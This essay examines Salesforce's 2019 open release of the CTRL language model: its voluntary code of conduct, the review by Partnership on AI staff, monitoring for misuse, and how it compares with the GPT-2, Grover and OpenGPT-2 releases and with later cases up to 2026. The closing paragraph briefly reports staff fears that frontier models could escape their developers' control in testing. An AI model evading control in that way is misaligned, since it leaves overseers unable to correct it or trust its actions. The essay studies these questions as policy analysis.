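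The research team also held a scenario exercise in which they imagined plausible long-term futures and looked for malicious uses, focusing on what was possible rather than what was probable. Keskar and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that formal risk assessment has a poor record of identifying the most profound effects of new technology, especially when people dispute the assumptions. The exercise was a sensible way to identify risks but less useful for deciding whether to accept them, because a developer making that decision needs at least a rough idea of how likely and how serious each risk is. Leibowicz and colleagues had put likelihood and severity near the top of their list of questions for reviewers.

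The findings of the exercise do not appear in the paper or the README. The warnings in the announcement about political influence and false attribution are too general to show what the team had in mind. The paper's own examples include invented CNN reports, so the team can hardly have overlooked fake news. But readers can't tell whether it considered that use minor, thought that detectors would handle it, or accepted the risk. Leaving out some details was reasonable, since detailed plans for misuse might have helped people carry them out. A summary of the main risks and the team's response to each would have given those people little help.

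### The code of conduct and the seven questions

The README includes a code of conduct that asks people not to use CTRL to encourage, or make money from, violence, hate and division, damage to the environment, human rights abuses, or serious harm to anyone's health, whether physical or mental. Keskar and colleagues modelled the code on the Do No Harm and Just World licences, and hoped it would make users think when deciding how to use the technology. They state in the paper that it has "no legal force", and the actual licence, BSD-3, contains no such limits.

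The list is an odd one for a text generator. It doesn't mention deception, impersonation or spam, which were the main worries about GPT-2. "Hate, and division" would cover a good deal of political propaganda, but someone could use CTRL to write thousands of fake product reviews without breaking the code.

Later developers tried to make such limits binding. In 2022 the BigScience research project released its language model BLOOM under a licence that prohibits a list of uses, including spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who distributes a modified version must impose the same limits. These terms give a developer grounds to sue a company that breaks them, an option Salesforce gave up by choosing the BSD-3 licence. But an anonymous propagandist will ignore a licence as easily as a request. Binding terms would therefore have mattered mainly for identifiable businesses, and the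 CTRL team was at least honest in making only modest claims for its code.

The README also lists seven of the questions the team discussed before the release, taken from an early PAI draft. Some are practical, such as how much expertise a user would need and which groups the technology would harm most. Others are meant to prompt imaginative thinking, such as "How would a science fiction author turn your research into a dystopian story?" and a question about the worst possible use by someone with unlimited resources. The team invited users to send in answers, further questions and possible solutions, but did not publish its own answers. Its answers would have been more useful than the questions, because the team knew CTRL better than anyone and had already discussed them.

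### Monitoring after the release

Salesforce set up an email address and asked users to write in about how they were using CTRL. It also asked them to document anything important they built with it. The team did not publish its own model card until seven months after it released the model. Keskar and colleagues planned to combine the emails with their own observations. They reasoned that most innovations are hard to forecast, so a developer should watch for unexpected harms, including unintended ones.

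The email request would miss people planning to do harm, because they won't report it. Varshney and colleagues had themselves observed that users mostly get pretrained models anonymously from public repositories, so a developer hears from conscientious users and has to find the others another way. Active observation, such as searching for public projects built on CTRL, could help, but such a search would not reveal a private influence campaign.

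Salesforce does not appear to have published any results from the monitoring. The README's updates, which run to April 2020, contain nothing about what people had used CTRL for, and the post about the detector contains no cases of misuse. The team could have found nothing worrying, received few emails or kept what it learned private, so the lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that the release was harmless.

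Varshney and colleagues compare monitoring to how the US Food and Drug Administration watches for side effects after a drug goes on sale and issues a recall if it proves unsafe. Salesforce could watch for misuse of CTRL and respond with a warning or a better detector, but it could not recall the weights. By April 2025 there were 207 copies of the project's code on GitHub, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. Those copies do not include the weights, which users downloaded separately, so the number of people who have the model is unknown.

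About five years after the release, the contributor xurantju added a notice to CTRL's page on Salesforce's Hugging Face account. According to the notice, the release is for research purposes only, and users should assess the model's accuracy, safety and fairness before deploying it. The notice also refers users to the company's acceptable use policies. Salesforce still listed the model under the BSD-3 license, which permits commercial use.

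## How the release compared with other decisions and entered the debate

Several groups besides OpenAI trained models close in size to the full GPT-2 during 2019, and each had to decide whether to publish the weights. They had no common rules and mostly decided without consulting one another. Salesforce published more at once than most of them, but CTRL was not the first model of its size available for anyone to download.

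| Model | What its makers published | Date in 2019 | Review or consultation | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Four sizes, smallest first | 14 February to 5 November | Own staff and four research partners | Time to study misuse |
| Connor Leahy's replication | A smaller model, but not the full-sized one | June | Public request for counterarguments, talks with OpenAI and a safety researcher | Support for a norm of caution |
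| Grover (Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington) | Smaller models, training code and detectors, then the largest model | Late May, then 17 September | The team's own study of likely attacks | Research on defences; by September, similar models were public |
| OpenGPT-2 (Brown University) | Full-sized model and a recreated dataset | 22 August | None reported | Copying was easy, and defenders needed the model |
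| CTRL (Salesforce) | Two full-sized models with code | 11 September | PAI staff, outside advisers, scenario exercise | Openness and research on defences |

### The other groups' reasons

The Grover team, at the University of Washington, built its own model partly because it could not study OpenAI's. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, OpenAI offered the team a demonstration of a middle-sized GPT-2 without the weights. The team started its project in April and finished it in late May. Before sharing the largest Grover with a researcher, the lead author, Rowan Zellers, looked up the person's name on Google.

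Zellers explained the policy in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). The largest model had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build a bigger one. Zellers also thought that existing models were too hard to control to do much damage, because propaganda has to stay on message. More than 30 research teams had received the largest model, but Zellers disliked having made up the rules for access without consulting anyone. He wanted the field to agree on rules that would discourage people from releasing an attack before a defence existed. Such rules would have counted against CTRL, which Salesforce released without a detector. Its control codes were also meant to solve the control problem that Zellers thought limited the damage from existing models.

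Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute, which had followed OpenAI's example, told MIT Technology Review in August that he applauded OpenAI's attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Leahy, then an undergraduate, came closest to breaking OpenAI's schedule but backed down. He announced in June that he would publish his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July, and invited readers to change his mind. OpenAI staff spent an hour explaining the risks to him but did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, then conceded that GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but argued that laboratories needed to get used to caution before anyone built something dangerous. Leahy agreed, and wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) that researchers should be able to delay a release without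 fear of ridicule.

He gave up little by withholding his copy, which turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, and he later agreed that the decision was symbolic. In *Addendum*, he admitted to "rookie mistakes" in his evaluation, such as letting the training and test data mix. His case shows that an argument about norms can persuade someone whom an argument about harm did not, although the model he withheld did not work well.

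Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown students who made OpenGPT-2, had also wanted to study GPT-2 and failed to get access. They published a model of GPT-2's full size two days after OpenAI reported that none was public. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, a great many others could too. They estimated that training cost about $50,000. Shevlane found that the whole project had used around $500,000 of free computing from Google, most of it wasted. The students trained ten versions, and the first was the best. An attacker without a sponsor might have had to pay for some failed attempts, but could also have succeeded by luck on the first.

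Cohen had complained that the delay did little to slow replication, and his own project supports this, since OpenAI's refusal to grant access helped prompt a public copy. Google also helped replication, as Leahy and the Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL teams all trained their models on its cloud service. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's processors. Google therefore had a commercial reason to want copies of a model whose spread OpenAI, a much smaller company, was trying to slow.

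Other companies went along with the delay. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a small version of its text generator, although it thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news. Nvidia withheld Megatron's weights, which a senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane thinks companies find this kind of restraint easier than universities do, because their managers can block publication and they already employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff. Salesforce also had managers and ethics staff, but it used the ethics staff to help prepare a full release.

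### OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2

OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, 55 days after CTRL. It acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, without naming any, but said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process". It also published what it had learned about the risks.

Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

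| Version of GPT-2 | Credibility out of 10 | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1,558 million | 6.91 | 0.19 |

OpenAI said that the small final gain made it more inclined to release the model. This reasoning is partly sound, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and could not be recalled. But a developer who compares each version only with the last can reach almost any level in small steps, and the full model gained 0.84 over the version released in May. An average may also understate how useful the model would be to a propagandist. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which OpenAI updated for the November release, the largest model was better mainly in its best outputs, and a person running a campaign can pick those. The Cornell researchers also found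 that readers who noticed errors often explained them away.

The second finding was that extremists could adapt the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got propaganda that was fairly consistent with each ideology. Grover, used as a detector, missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing by mistake, so even one or two hits in a hundred posts from the same account would be grounds for suspicion. Checking many posts this way is more practical than judging single ones, but it helps only against someone who posts a lot from accounts that an investigator can link.

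OpenAI's new detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other evidence, such as how fast an account was posting. How OpenAI built it bears on the argument over CTRL, because Zellers, Cohen and Salesforce had all defended release on the ground that defenders need the generator. OpenAI started instead from RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text, and found that it made a better detector than a GPT-2 of the same size. The detector still needed samples of GPT-2's output for training, but OpenAI had been publishing samples from all four sizes since May, while it was withholding the larger weights. The weights still had some value for defenders, who can't fine-tune the generator to see what an attacker might do with it if they have only samples, but the case for giving the weights to everyone looks weaker than it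 did in the summer.

Finally, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Users there discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February announcement, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but admitted that it could not see what skilled groups were doing in private. It therefore had good evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about the states that Howard had worried about most.

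### Whether CTRL changed the timing

CTRL probably made OpenAI more willing to release the full GPT-2 model, but there is little sign that it brought the date forward. On 20 August, three weeks before CTRL, OpenAI had said that it planned to release the largest version in "a few months", and it did so eleven weeks later. That timing also fits its earlier releases of new sizes in February, May and August.

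However, the senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models did contribute to the decision. This is consistent with OpenAI's public statement that it had kept to its plan, because the plan had always allowed for what others were likely to publish. The employee's remark also applies to models other than CTRL. OpenGPT-2 came out before CTRL and the full Grover six days after it, and Zellers's team cited the other public models as a reason for its own release. Shevlane calls CTRL the "final nail in the coffin" of the staged release, which is fair if it means that CTRL left little for OpenAI to protect. If the Middlebury results had alarmed OpenAI in October, it could still have postponed the release, but an extremist group could have fine-tuned CTRL or OpenGPT-2 instead.

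By Shevlane's estimate, OpenAI's policy delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months.

### CTRL and the Partnership on AI project

OpenAI mentioned CTRL in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, at the end of a paragraph on how other groups had approached publication. It did not treat the release as a breach of the norms it was trying to establish, and noted that Salesforce had published an analysis of the societal implications alongside the model, in a paper by Varshney and colleagues. OpenAI also thanked Varshney for comments on earlier drafts of its report. A footnote gives two examples of PAI members "already trialling processes" built on PAI's publication norms project: Salesforce's decision, and a PAI committee that advised Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon on a contest to detect faked videos.

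OpenAI had some reason to be generous, because it had been working with PAI on the project since June and a large company's use of the draft made the project look useful. It may still have had Salesforce partly in mind when it recommended that laboratories communicate better before publication. The CTRL team had not contacted OpenAI's policy staff before the release, and OpenAI wrote that it had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2.

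A member of PAI's staff told Shevlane much of what Salesforce had left out about the "pre-release review". Salesforce dealt with PAI's employees, and nobody consulted the companies and civil society groups that belong to PAI. The employees gave Salesforce the draft questions but did not recommend for or against release, which they did not see as their role. Salesforce worked through the questions internally and sent back a summary of its conclusions, but not its answers. It told Shevlane that the answers were confidential, and it had asked the PAI staff to sign non-disclosure agreements. When the staff read the draft paper, they worried that readers would think PAI's members had taken part, and asked Salesforce to make it clearer that they had not.

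The trial OpenAI cited was closer to a self-assessment questionnaire than to an outside review. Such a questionnaire can still be useful, since a good question may bring up a risk nobody had considered. But the trial did not solve the problem Varshney and colleagues had identified, that developers judge their own work poorly.

PAI later put the questions on its website, and in 2021 it published recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. One recommendation was to consider possible harms earlier in a project, as many guests at its 2019 dinner had wanted. The recommendations were voluntary, so a company in Salesforce's position could still have made the decision alone.

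### Later scholarship

Most of the academic discussion is about GPT-2 and usually treats CTRL as a reply to it. Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya's working paper on release practices for synthetic media came out in July 2019, too early to cover CTRL. In their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe briefly discuss Salesforce's position as an example of the argument from computer security.

Shevlane gives CTRL much more attention in the thesis and is harsher about it. He describes the Salesforce researchers as "defecting" from the staged release while taking care to look ethical, and calls their engagement with society theatrical. He also objects to Salesforce's claim that the release would "foster transparency", because a model's weights reveal very little about how the company reached its decision. He thinks that when researchers describe a model as knowledge, it is easy to forget that they are also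 handing out a working tool.

He mainly criticises the argument by Varshney and colleagues that a model's effects depend mostly on its users, because fine-tuning costs so little compared with training. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in costs, arguing that because so few organisations can afford training, the developer has unusual influence over how people use the model and gives it up by posting the weights. On the question of release, OpenAI's argument is stronger. Cheap fine-tuning makes a published model hard to govern, which is a reason to think carefully before publishing it.

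Shevlane also finds it circular for researchers to say that scientists can't restrain themselves and then use this as a reason not to show restraint. That is a fair criticism of how the CTRL team used the argument.

### Release decisions since then

OpenAI got around its 2019 dilemma in June 2020, when it began offering access to GPT-3, a model with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, through an interface to its own servers. Outsiders could study and use the model without holding a copy, and OpenAI could monitor them, vet developers and cut off anyone who broke its rules. The same policy employee told Shevlane that this dealt with "some unfinished business from GPT-2". The interface also gave OpenAI a product to sell. GPT-2 itself soon stopped being worth protecting. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by June 2024 a model of its class cost around $20 to train from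 scratch.

When OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025, it released both of its gpt-oss models at once. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below the "high" risk level in its own safety rules. Middlebury had done something similar with GPT-2, but only after the smaller versions were public.

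The closest recent parallel to GPT-2 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was good at finding security flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, compares this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, whose dangers OpenAI had likewise promoted while withholding the model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* draws the same comparison but presents the evidence as much stronger this time, since Mythos had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers.

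The delay also had a clearer purpose. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software, with $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. There was no comparable fix for fake text in 2019. However, fixes protect only those who install them, and Just Security notes that organisations have often taken weeks or months to do so, while attackers may need only minutes or hours to exploit a flaw. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic followed in June with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that restricts what users can do.

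Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by November 2026 some employees at the two companies doubted that their strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The worry in 2019 was that strangers would misuse a released model. These employees also feared that the companies could not control the models in their own tests. Withholding the weights does not address that risk, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".
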